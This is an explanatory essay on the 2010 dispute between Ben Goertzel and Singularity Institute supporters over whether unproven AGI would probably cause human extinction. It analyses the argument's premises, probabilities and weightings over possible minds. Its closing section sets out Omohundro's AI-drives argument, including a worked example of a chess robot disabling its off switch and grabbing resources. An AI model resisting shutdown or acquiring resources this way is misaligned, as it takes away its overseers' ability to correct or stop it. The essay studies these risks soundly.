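# The "Scary Idea" dispute: would most possible AGI designs be lethal?

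## What was the 2010 dispute, and who took part?

The "Scary Idea" dispute is a disagreement about whether advanced artificial intelligence would, by default, kill everyone. It began in October 2010, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejected on his blog a view he had often heard from people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. The view was that anyone who builds a sufficiently advanced AI without first proving its design safe will very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel, who was trying to build such an AI himself, called this the institute's "Scary Idea", which gave the dispute its name.

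An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can learn and reason across roughly the same range of tasks as people. Most AI in 2010 was narrow: a chess program played chess and could do nothing else. Goertzel is perhaps best known for coining the term AGI in about 2004, according to *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an account of a podcast interview with him. He uses the term a little differently from most people. He cares whether a machine can draw inferences well beyond its training data, and prefers not to measure it against an adult human. This difference matters little to the 2010 argument, since both sides had in mind machines that would reach the human level and then pass it.

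"Friendly AI" was the institute's term for an AGI designed so that its goals reliably remain good for humans, even after it becomes far more intelligent than its designers and perhaps rewrites much of its own code. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

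### Goertzel and the institute

The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, studied the safety of AGI and was not trying to build one. Its best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow who never attended college. Scientific American called him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Yudkowsky had set out his case in several hundred blog posts, many on Less Wrong, a community blog connected with the institute. Many of the people who argued with Goertzel in 2010 read that blog but did not work for the institute.

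Goertzel ran an AI company, Novamente, founded the AGI conference series, and led OpenCog, an open-source project whose software he hoped would grow into a general intelligence. He was also something of an insider at the institute, and he described his history there in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the post that started the dispute proper. In 2008 the institute and Novamente together provided the seed money for OpenCog, which began from code that Novamente released. The institute's share paid a couple of programmers to extract that code from Novamente's proprietary system. During this period Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though by his own account OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship cooled when the institute's leadership passed from Tyler Emerson to Michael Vassar. The institute decided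 that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after a while Goertzel gave up the title. He was still one of its advisers when he wrote the post.

A commenter on Less Wrong who referred to the institute as "us" gave a less friendly account. The commenter wrote that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and that Emerson had merely once thought a project of his worth funding. Another reader asked why Goertzel had then been called Director of Research, and was told that the title had been Emerson's mistake. The two accounts differ more in tone than in fact, since in both Goertzel held the title but did very little directing. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) still introduced him as a former director of research at MIRI.

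Personal relations seem to have been good. Vassar sat on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that Goertzel chaired. Anna Salamon, also of the institute, had been a guest speaker in an online class that Goertzel taught with his father. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had argued about these questions for years on email lists, and once on a panel at a 2006 workshop on AGI. Goertzel also spoke at the Singularity Summits, the conferences that the institute hosted. At the 2009 summit, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he recalled that he had called a talk in 2006 "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and told the audience that he now had seven years left. (The ten years had carried a caveat: they assumed that people really tried.)

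Goertzel knew the institute's people and had heard their views directly, which gives some weight to his complaint that nobody had ever shown him a proper argument for the Scary Idea. The complaint deserves less weight as a judgment of Yudkowsky's writings, because Goertzel said he had "at least skimmed" everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and elsewhere that he had read most of the Less Wrong posts only lightly.

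### The funding post and its comments

The dispute was triggered by a request for money that Goertzel made in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, published on 10 October 2010. He had just finished the last chapter of a 900-page book describing CogPrime, the design that OpenCog was meant to implement, and he believed this design could be used to build a human-level thinking machine. He had been refining it since about 1996 and estimated that he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of it, though he added that 40% of a brain would not do 40% of what a whole brain does.

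His first goal was what he called an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual-world character with roughly the general intelligence of a small child. He gave the example of a system that could respond sensibly to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks." People would then teach the toddler, study it and use it as a platform for more capable systems.

He wanted a team of 33: about ten AI programmers, five people on infrastructure, five on robotics, five on the virtual world, five in support roles, himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager. At an average of $130,000 each, including overheads, salaries came to about $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office, for a total of $25 million over five years. He thought the total might fall to $10 million or $13 million in a cheaper country. He bet that five years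 would be enough, but allowed that the project might take three years or as many as eight.

These numbers matter to the dispute because they show how close Goertzel thought he was. If he had been describing a project for the next century, a warning about its consequences could have waited. He was telling readers that the first stage of human-level AI could be reached for the price of one or two expensive houses, and some of them believed that the later stages would kill everyone.

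Several commenters thought that building AGI too early would be dangerous. One anonymous commenter was "quite glad" that the funding was missing, since nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI and a system able to improve itself would only bring the end closer. Further down, an anonymous commenter wrote that the first AGI had to be exactly right or the future would be lost. This commenter could accept building parts of such systems to learn from them, as long as nobody switched them on before the theory was complete, and later apologised for hoping that Goertzel would fail if he did not change his mind.

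A reader posting as nick012000 made the harshest comparison. If Goertzel were 99.9% sure that his AGI was safe, the reader argued, the remaining 0.1% chance of killing roughly six billion people would mean six million expected deaths. The reader concluded that going ahead on those terms was morally the same as committing the Holocaust.

The multiplication is correct, but the moral equivalence does not follow from it. Goertzel pointed out that accepting a small chance of catastrophe, in the belief that the benefits outweigh it, is different from carrying out a massacre. He also objected that the same reasoning would forbid publishing a genetics paper, because it might one day help someone make a bioweapon. Another commenter immediately used expected deaths to argue in favor of building AGI, citing the tens of millions of people who die every year and whom an AGI might help to save.

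Goertzel also complained that his critics had changed their claim during this exchange, a complaint that recurs throughout the dispute. They had begun by saying that an AGI without a guarantee of Friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone. When he asked for the argument, he said, they fell back on saying that he could not be sure it *wouldn't*. He agreed with the second claim but thought it was completely different from the first.

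Goertzel called his critics' view paranoid and suggested that people had got the idea as children from evil robots in films. One reader, posting as Bo, told him that he was underestimating the people who held it. Other commenters offered fundraising ideas, one complained that OpenCog did nothing, and at least two who had leaned towards the institute's side wrote that the discussion had made them more doubtful of it. Bo wanted a serious debate without the hostility and asked Goertzel to set out his reasons in public. Goertzel replied that he would try to find the time if someone gave him a short list of the institute's key points.

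### The reply of 29 October

More requests reached him by email over the following weeks, and on 29 October he published his answer. His list of key points has four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random would be unlikely to care about humans, and the last is that a rapid, self-driven rise in an AI's intelligence would probably end badly unless the design was provably Friendly. He stressed that the list was his own summary of things he had often heard, not a quotation.

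The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished Goertzel's post, which brought it to readers beyond his blog. Excerpts also appeared on Less Wrong, where a thread under the same title (2010) drew many comments from the people best placed to defend the Singularity Institute's view. One commenter found it odd that Goertzel complained of having to construct the argument himself, since his version matched what the commenter had been reading on the site all along. Others looked for a single document that someone could have sent him. By 1 November, the site had a separate post on what the Singularity Institute should publish.

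Goertzel's post accepted much of the concern about AI risk. He agreed that AGI was a potential existential risk and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, though he thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could do the same. He called the ethics of AGI "a Very Important Problem". He worried that malicious people might get hold of early AGIs, and that others might hastily build a superhuman AGI "that then does bad things of its own volition". The institute had a very similar fear, but Goertzel thought such an AGI would result from recklessness, which careful builders could avoid. According to the Scary Idea, even careful builders would most likely produce one if they lacked a proof.

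Goertzel also shared much of the institute's outlook on the future. He hoped to become "a transhuman superbeing", and wanted ordinary humans to be able to carry on as they were if they preferred. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, took up the argument with him in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with points of agreement, including that involuntary death is bad and avoidable with the right technology, and that humanity is on a risky course in general.

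Goertzel did not accept that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety was *highly likely* to end the human race, and he wrote that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. He also doubted that anyone could produce such a proof for a machine that would run on realistic hardware. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) again judged a guarantee of Friendliness unlikely to be possible, but they rejected the idea that this left only a choice between throttling AGI research and plunging ahead blindly, because people could still work to improve the odds.

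He wrote that most of the well-informed futurists who had come into close contact with the institute's perspective did not accept the Scary Idea either, and he named the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He gave no references, and a Less Wrong reader asked for one for Bostrom. Bostrom had certainly urged caution about superintelligence, but it was unclear how likely he thought disaster was.

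The answer mattered to Goertzel's own work. He wrote that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects or even publish theoretical papers on how to build AGI. Until someone found a provably safe design, such a person should work only on looking for one. He gave this as the reason the institute's own researchers were doing no practical AGI work. For him, it would have meant closing OpenCog, shelving the 900-page book and giving up hope of a $25 million donation. If the idea was wrong, stopping would delay the benefits he expected from AGI, including cures for diseases and help in protecting people against other dangerous technologies.

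Goertzel's proposal to build early, limited "toddler" AGIs made compromise difficult. He wanted to build them partly to learn how such systems behave, including how ethically, so that humanity could use that knowledge to decide whether to go ahead or pause. To a critic who accepted the Scary Idea, the experiment itself was dangerous, because an early system might improve itself beyond anyone's control before the researchers had learned what they needed from it.

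## What exactly was the claim, and what argument was offered for it?

Goertzel worded the Scary Idea in three different, non-equivalent ways in his October post. In the text that IEET republished, he starts with the bluntest version, which says that if he or anybody else trying to build advanced AGI succeeds, they are "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". He then limits the danger to advanced AGI built without a provably non-dangerous design. Later, when he asks whether such a proof is possible, he replaces "highly likely" with "almost sure". Goertzel knew that he was approximating, and he wanted a wording that was fair and would not annoy too many people.

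### Three claims under one name

People who argued about the idea in 2010 often moved between three claims. The possible-minds claim is that most possible minds would be lethal to humans if they became powerful enough. The carelessness claim is that an AGI built carelessly would probably be lethal. The no-proof claim, which is the Scary Idea proper, is that any AGI built without a safety proof would probably be lethal, however careful its builders were.

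The carelessness claim does not follow from the possible-minds claim. Nearly all possible sequences of a thousand letters are gibberish, yet a note scribbled in a hurry is still in English, because people do not choose letters at random. Similarly, a careless AGI project might produce something mediocre, useless or mildly harmful even if almost every possible mind would be lethal.

The carelessness claim also doesn't entail the no-proof claim. A parachute that a child stuffed into its bag will probably fail, but one that a trained packer folded and inspected nearly always opens, even though the packer has no mathematical proof that it will. AGI may be unlike parachutes, but someone has to explain why.

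If every AGI built without a proof of safety is probably lethal, then so is every carelessly built one, because a careless builder would have no proof. The no-proof claim is therefore harder to establish than the claim about careless builders. Goertzel needed his critics to establish the no-proof claim because he did not intend to be careless.

The average risk across AGI projects can be high even when one project's risk is much lower. Suppose that nine out of ten projects are careless and each has a 0.9 chance of killing everyone, while the tenth is careful and has a 0.1 chance. A project picked at random then has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of killing everyone. The claim that an unproven AGI is highly likely to be lethal would be true on average but false of the careful project.

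A reader in the Less Wrong thread doubted that the distinction mattered much, and asked how the hastily built AGI that Goertzel himself feared differed from the Scary Idea, since at least one idiot would always keep going when everyone else drew back. Another reader answered by comparing the two fears to fears about nuclear physics. If people might one day use nuclear weapons to overthrow civilisation, we can try to control who has the weapons, but if any nuclear reaction will set the atmosphere on fire, nobody can be allowed to start one. The first reader has a point about policy, since a careless project would kill the careful builders along with everyone else. That is a reason to stop the careless project, but it does not show that OpenCog would have been lethal.

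### The four premises and Goertzel's verdicts

The argument Goertzel pieced together begins with the claim that a mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. It might ignore people and be willing to reuse their molecules for its own purposes. Goertzel found this "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced. He thought great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would make a mind reluctant to crush other sentient beings, though he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

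Goertzel then turned to the premise that human value is complex and fragile. As he stated it, an AGI with roughly human-like values may not be good enough, because its values are likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for ours. He doubted this. Human values have changed a good deal over history and already take several forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI and other technology. To him, this made them look fairly robust.

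The next premise is that once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and humans will have little hope of stopping it. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that is too fast for people to intervene. Goertzel thought one was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds confidently. He considered it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

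The last premise is that a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist, unless the takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how probable this was. He suspected it depended on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify over the coming years and decades by experimenting with early systems.

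He concluded that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. He agreed "much less" with the last three premises than with the one about random minds, which is weaker than saying that those three are false. He mostly said that nobody knew about takeoff and its consequences, and someone who has no idea whether a probability is 0.1 or 0.9 can reject the argument for "highly likely" without having one for "unlikely".

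Goertzel's answer to the last premise also addresses a narrower class of designs than the premise does. The premise covers every design that lacks a proof of friendliness, while he discussed an AGI that was apparently but not provably friendly to humans, the sort he hoped to build after years of studying artificial toddlers. He could be uncertain about that sort of AGI and still be nearly certain that a hastily built one would be a disaster.

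### The argument in numbers

The four premises do different jobs. The ones about takeoff and unproven designs carry the argument, while the ones about random minds and fragile value are reasons for believing that a takeoff from an unproven design ends badly. Once an advanced AGI exists without a safety proof, the chance that it kills everyone is:

P(lethal) = P(takeoff) × P(lethal, given a takeoff) + P(no takeoff) × P(lethal, given no takeoff)

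Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is 0.5 and the chance of a lethal result after one is 0.9. The chance of extinction through a hard takeoff is then 0.45. The total must also include lethal outcomes without a hard takeoff, which Goertzel's premises do not mention. For example, an AGI might improve over decades, gain control of more and more of the economy, and only then turn out to want something incompatible with human life. One Less Wrong reader argued that people already fail to restrain corporations and political parties that pursue the wrong goals, although these are less intelligent than a well-educated human, and asked how anyone would curb something near or above the human level. If the chance of extinction without a hard takeoff is 0.2, these slower routes add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which brings the total to 0.55 and makes extinction more likely than not.

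The table gives a few more combinations.

| Chance of a hard takeoff | Chance of a lethal result after one | Chance of a lethal result without one | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |

If "highly likely" means a probability of at least 0.9, the argument requires very high estimates. The overall probability of a lethal result is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without a takeoff, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Someone who thinks that a takeoff would be lethal with probability 0.95, and slower development with probability 0.2, must put the chance of a takeoff at about 0.93 to reach 0.9 overall. The alternative is to hold that unproven AGI is nearly always lethal at any speed, in which case the takeoff premise adds little to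 the argument.

The premises in Goertzel's version are too weak for its conclusion. A "fairly likely" takeoff, followed by a result that is "highly likely" to be bad, does not make extinction "highly likely". If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.54. Goertzel's own summary of the argument uses "probably" for both steps, and two probable steps can multiply to less than a half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A defender can repair the argument by raising the chance of a takeoff or by adding the slower routes, but Goertzel does neither in his list.

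The end of the argument has a smaller gap, because an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist will not necessarily kill them all. People do not respect ants' right to exist, and many ants survive. One Less Wrong reader saw "a lot of wiggle room" between an AGI that fails to serve our specific values and one that ends the human race. If a takeoff almost always produced the wrong values, but the wrong values were lethal only 60% of the time, the 0.9 in the example would drop to about 0.6. Defenders would answer that a powerful AGI with other goals would have a use for the matter we are made of, as the premise about random minds suggests. This may be right, but it is a further step with its own probability.

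Writing an argument as a chain of probabilities still leaves the probabilities to be estimated. Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, applied the same method to a related argument. He thought a reasonable person could put the chance of machines bootstrapping themselves to greater intelligence, given the step before it, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. In his view, an estimate above 0.9 would discount bottlenecks that nobody understands yet, and one far below 0.1 would require some deep insight into why bootstrapping is impossible. For the next step he allowed 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.02 to 0.81. If Nielsen's ranges are about right, reasonable people who read the same arguments in 2010 could have reached almost any view of the Scary Idea except great confidence.

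### The unstated step

None of the four premises links the random mind at the start of the argument to the AGI that somebody builds. Goertzel made that link in his summary, where the takeoff leads to a superhuman AGI with "an architecture drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that do not fit human values well enough to keep humans around.

The words "drawn from" carry a lot of weight. Imagine a thousand possible designs, of which 999 are lethal. A builder who picks blindly has a 0.999 chance of picking a lethal one. A builder who knows something about the designs, and manages to pick the safe one half the time, has a 0.5 chance. The proportion of lethal designs is the same in both cases. What differs is how the builder chooses, and the premise about random minds contains no information about that. (It is also unclear what "random" means for a set as vast as all possible minds,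 until someone says how to weight its members.)

A Less Wrong reader criticising Goertzel came close to stating the missing step. The reader could not believe that Goertzel expected researchers to keep an AI within the safe regions of the space of possible minds *unconsciously*, and argued that if we reject this possibility, some version of the last premise follows from the ones about random minds and fragile value. But researchers might also stay within the safe regions deliberately, by teaching a system, watching how it behaves and discarding the versions that behave badly, which is roughly what Goertzel proposed. The reader's inference assumes that such efforts would make little difference. Whether builders' choices resemble a random choice is a large, separate question.

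Goertzel does not seem to have noticed how much he was conceding. The premises about takeoff and unproven designs already lead to the conclusion, so anyone who grants them can skip the "drawn from" step. That step matters to someone who accepts that random minds are rarely friendly and wants to know why this should worry an AGI builder. Goertzel was nearly in that position. He could have accepted the premise about random minds entirely and still objected that he would not be choosing one at random.

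### Was the reconstruction fair?

The reader who found Goertzel's version "completely congruent" with what Less Wrong had been publishing also thought his step-by-step approach to AGI seemed reasonable and asked whether anyone had shown that Friendliness could be proved at all, so this reader was not simply taking the institute's side. Kaj Sotala also seemed content to use Goertzel's list. Another reader had recommended Sotala's short paper on how an AGI might become dangerous as a summary of the institute's position. Sotala explained that the paper covered the ways an AGI might become more powerful than humanity, which corresponded to the third premise of the reconstruction, but not what such an AGI would want.

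The clearest complaint concerned fragility. One reader objected that the main problem had always been the difficulty of building a roughly human-like value system in the first place, not the risk that it might drift away from ours. The reader added that most AGI programmers underestimate how complex human values are and reach for "hacky" solutions. This complaint seems correct, and it weakens Goertzel's reply. That human values have survived centuries of change may be some comfort about drift, but it has no bearing on whether a programmer could get them into a machine.

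Goertzel accepted much of this point elsewhere in the same post. He wrote that human value is nebulous, fuzzy and always shifting, and that people grasp it mostly through experience and empathy, which makes it hard to turn into a precise goal. The objecting reader remarked that Goertzel presented this almost as a counterpoint to Yudkowsky, who had given the complexity of value as a reason for extra care. Goertzel concluded instead that if nobody can write human values down, the best way to pass them on is probably to interact with the AGI in real life. His wording of the premise obscures the fact that both sides agreed values are hard to specify and disagreed about whether teaching could replace specification.

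Other readers thought Goertzel had misunderstood "provably", a word he complained people rarely explained. He guessed that it meant an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable, and he objected that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. The reader who had complained about fragility thought Yudkowsky wanted people to have a good understanding of human morality before building anything, and that the AGI would produce the proof for itself, to check that rewriting its own code would leave its values intact. The reader compared Yudkowsky's approach to fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program by first working out how the whole program operates, instead of just patching the line that seems to cause the trouble. The reader thought Goertzel had mistaken this for a demand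 for mathematical certainty about the world.

If this reader was right, Goertzel's objection about physics is much weaker, and the institute's demand is easier to meet. But the no-proof claim then becomes the claim that any AGI is probably lethal if its builders do not deeply understand human values and have not ensured that those values survive self-modification. That is more plausible than the original and closer to the carelessness claim. Goertzel did not invent the strong version, though, because other readers took the demand for proof literally. One wrote that the target was so small that anything but a proof left about a 0% chance of a good outcome.

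### The "default case" and the missing number

Readers in the thread also looked for a document from the institute that set out the argument. The nearest candidate was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". One reader went through its 44 pages and found little resembling the argument Goertzel wanted, but did find a claim that intelligence could increase rapidly with a "dominant" probability. That claim supports the takeoff premise and is stronger than Goertzel's "fairly likely", but it is not a number, and it concerns the takeoff rather than the chance that everyone dies.

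Someone else suggested Yudkowsky's post "What I Think, If Not Why", but conceded that its title explained why it would not satisfy Goertzel. Goertzel already knew Yudkowsky's views and was asking for the reasons behind them.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but had not said "Stop", because he did not realise, on a gut level, that nature was allowed to kill him. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had thought of the future as indestructible. This is a good reason to take extinction seriously as a possibility, as Goertzel already did. It doesn't show how likely extinction is, because a seat belt is worth wearing whether the chance of a crash is one in ten or one in a million.

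Yudkowsky had also described disaster as the "default case", and people in the thread argued about what he meant. One reader took it to mean whatever will most probably happen unless someone takes specific steps to avoid it. If you knock down a beehive, for example, the default case is that you get stung, and you avoid it by wearing a bee-keeper's suit. The reader argued that, likewise, programs nearly always have bugs in their untested parts, so a self-improving AGI would be likely to have bugs in the part that is supposed to stop it from killing us.

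A sceptical reader said the phrase made the point while staying too vague to attract critics. If someone selling backup software announced that the default case for your next operating system upgrade was a crash, you might question the announcement. Another reader pointed out that companies that ship operating systems employ people to prevent crashes, and asked why AGI should have no quality control. The reply was that it should, but that nobody yet knew how to check whether an arbitrary AI was Friendly.

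On the beehive reading, the "default case" supports the carelessness claim. It describes what happens to people who take no precautions but leaves open how much precautions would help, and Goertzel planned to take several. The no-proof claim needs the further assumption that only a proof would give enough protection. Some readers did assume this, because they thought that just running the AGI to test it might set off the takeoff. The argument then depends on the takeoff premise, which Goertzel was unsure about.

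Nobody in the thread produced a probability of extinction from the institute's publications. In early November, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, by a Less Wrong user called XiXiDu, asked the institute what its numbers were and how it had arrived at them. The closest anyone came was a 2005 remark by Yudkowsky about what would follow if Goertzel's company, Novamente, finished first. A reader compared it with a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which had put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5%, and called Yudkowsky highly overconfident.

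Another reader replied that these were probabilities of two different things. The poll gave the chance that somebody builds an AGI *and* it turns out unfriendly, while Yudkowsky had assumed that Novamente builds one. The correction is right, and it can matter a lot. If the people at the conference thought there was a 0.5 chance of anyone building an AGI in the period they had in mind, their 5% implies that an AGI would be lethal with probability 0.1. If they thought the chance was only 0.06, the same 5% implies about 0.83, which most people would call highly likely.

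One reader defended the Scary Idea using a much lower probability of disaster, 1%. The reader assigned a value of 1 to successful AGI development, −1,000,000 to the end of humanity and perhaps the universe, and 0 to stopping to work on Friendliness first. Going ahead is then worth 0.99 − 10,000, or about −9,999. Even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and there were no danger otherwise, the expected value would still be about −99. The arithmetic is correct, but Goertzel had denied that disaster was highly likely, and someone who puts its chance at 1% agrees with him on that point.

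## Would a mind picked at random care about humans?

Goertzel came closest to accepting the premise that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. Nobody has observed this set of possible minds. To assess the premise, we need to know what the set contains and how a mind would be picked from it. We also need to know why a mind that merely doesn't care about people would harm them.

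### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman described this space in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". He thought it unhelpful to divide the world into things with minds and things without, because there are many sorts of mind that differ in many ways. He wanted researchers to chart their similarities and differences instead. In later work, he distinguished "design space", the possible designs for behaving systems, from "niche space", the possible sets of requirements a design might have to meet. Many different designs can succeed, as they do in biology, and comparing two usually reveals trade-offs rather than one that is better overall. Comparing minds in this way doesn't require picking one at random, and it doesn't show how likely each kind is to arise.

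In a 2008 blog post on the design space of minds in general, Yudkowsky warned against treating AIs as a natural class, like humans. He asked readers to picture a map on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people in some recognisable sense. A larger region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the map holds everything else, including AIs too strange for any of these groups. Yudkowsky complained that people ask what "AIs" will do even though the word covers most of the map. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar point by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem vastly different to us, but they are close neighbours in the space of possible minds, and you might not be able to tell whose brain was whose.

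Yudkowsky also wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years. A reader objected that a shared part does not make two things similar. English novels and English menus both contain the word "the", but an English novel is more like a Russian novel than like a menu. How alike two minds are therefore depends on what we compare, and an AI might have no part in common with a human brain and still want much the same things as we do.

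### The trillion-bit argument

In his post, Yudkowsky uses a counting argument against sweeping statements about minds. He considers every mind that someone could specify in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the trillionth power of these specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. A statement about all of these minds, such as "every intelligent mind is kind", has that many chances to be false, because one exception is enough, while a statement that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement, draws the same contrast for possible AIs.

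A claim about all possible minds can be true even though each mind is a chance for it to be false. For example, no mind could finish writing out all the prime numbers, because they never end. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases by limiting himself to logically consistent properties. His count therefore makes it likely that at least one possible superintelligence is unkind, provided that nothing about great intelligence rules out unkindness.

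Among humans, intelligence does not guarantee moral behaviour. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) lists scientists who showed "genuinely evil behaviour" when they had the opportunity, including Shirō Ishii, who ran lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army.

The argument thus refutes the claim that every intelligent mind is kind, but it has no bearing on Goertzel's premise, which is about how often minds are kind. A thousand of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 are perfect squares, so the statement "none of these is a perfect square" is false, yet 99.9% of them are not perfect squares. Similarly, there could be a huge number of unkind minds and a far larger number of kind ones. Yudkowsky himself concluded that people should resist generalising over all of mind design space, and anyone who agrees should also be wary of the claim that most minds are unfriendly.

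Counting bit strings also leaves out how the parts of a mind might be related. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges criticises people who reason about evolution as if every protein and body part were unrelated. Hands and feet have basically the same bones, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. The parts of a mind may be related too. For example, if a mind predicted other people's behaviour with the same machinery that produced its own feelings, becoming good at prediction might also make it somewhat sympathetic. Kindness would then be more common among intelligent minds than a count of strings would suggest.

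### Why "most minds" needs a measure

To say what fraction of possible minds is kind, we need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each mind. For a pack of 52 cards, the obvious measure gives each card 1/52. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated every mind as a piece of software and concluded that there are infinitely many. Infinitely many programs can't all have the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If each program had the same positive probability, however small, the total would exceed 1, and if each had zero, the total would be zero.

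One solution is to cap the length, as Yudkowsky did, and weight every bit string equally. Long strings then dominate. With a cap of a trillion bits, slightly more than half of the strings have exactly a trillion bits, and about 99.9% are within nine bits of the cap. Most of the strings would also be noise, so someone has to decide which ones count as minds before working out any fraction. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that it offered no test for this. Human brains counted as minds and natural selection did not, while AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, might or might not.

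Another solution is to weight minds by simplicity. A program's weight halves with every additional bit, so it equals the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. If two minds differ only in their goals, and one goal takes *k* more bits to specify, the mind with that goal has 2^-*k* times the weight of the other. For *k* = 20, this is about one in a million.

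Equal weighting and simplicity weighting can give opposite answers about the same minds. In one toy space of minds that differ only in their goals, a thousand minds have simple goals that ignore people, such as counting grains of sand, and each of these goals takes 100 bits to specify. Another million minds care about people, each in a slightly different way, and their goals take 120 bits each. Under equal weighting, 99.9% of the minds care about people. Under simplicity weighting, each mind that cares about people has 1/1,048,576 of the weight of an indifferent one, so the whole million weigh slightly less than one indifferent mind and get only about 0.1% of the total weight.

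The toy space overstates how common kindness is, because it leaves out all the complicated goals that have nothing to do with people. In the real space, these must vastly outnumber the complicated goals that favour us, since the welfare of one species on one planet is a very specific goal. The premise about random minds is therefore plausible under either measure.

The argument still doesn't give a number, because nobody knows how large *k* is. An intelligent mind that lived among people would need a detailed model of them anyway, and the goal of helping them get what they want might then take only a few more bits. If *k* is 3, a kind mind has an eighth of the weight of an indifferent one. If the goal had to spell out human welfare from scratch and *k* were 1,000, the kind mind would have less than one part in 10^300 of the indifferent mind's weight. Bostrom thought it would be easier to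 create an AI that only counted the grains of sand on Boracay, or only calculated the digits of pi, than one with human-like values, which suggests he would have expected a fairly large *k*.

Readers briefly discussed how to weight possible minds in the Less Wrong thread on *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. One said it was obviously true that mind design space contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. Another agreed that it contains all those points but said "some weird points are weighted much less heavily".

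If simpler minds are given more weight, a mind devoted to humans in particular is unusual, even though people used to other people would find a brilliant mind with no feeling for anyone else stranger. We cannot use a general measure over possible minds to get the relevant weights for an AI that somebody actually builds, because those depend on the builder's methods, including how training selects among minds.

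### Why indifference could kill

A mind that doesn't care about humans need not hate them, and plenty of things that don't care about us are harmless. The best-known argument that a *powerful* indifferent AI would be dangerous came from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He presented it in March 2008 at the first conference in the AGI series that Goertzel founded, and Goertzel co-edited the proceedings. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) identified several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

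Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess-playing robot as his main example. He said that unless its designers were very careful, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Being turned off would be a terrible result by the robot's own standard, because it would play no more chess, so it would try to prevent this even though nobody gave it a wish to live. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these are useful for almost any goal, and it would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt in getting them.

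Suppose the robot expects to play a billion games, and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. On average, the switch then prevents a million games. If the robot can disable the switch in the time it takes to play ten games, it gains 100,000 times as many games as it gives up. This calculation doesn't depend on the owner's wishes or on anything specific to chess, so a robot that wanted to calculate digits of pi would reach the same decision.

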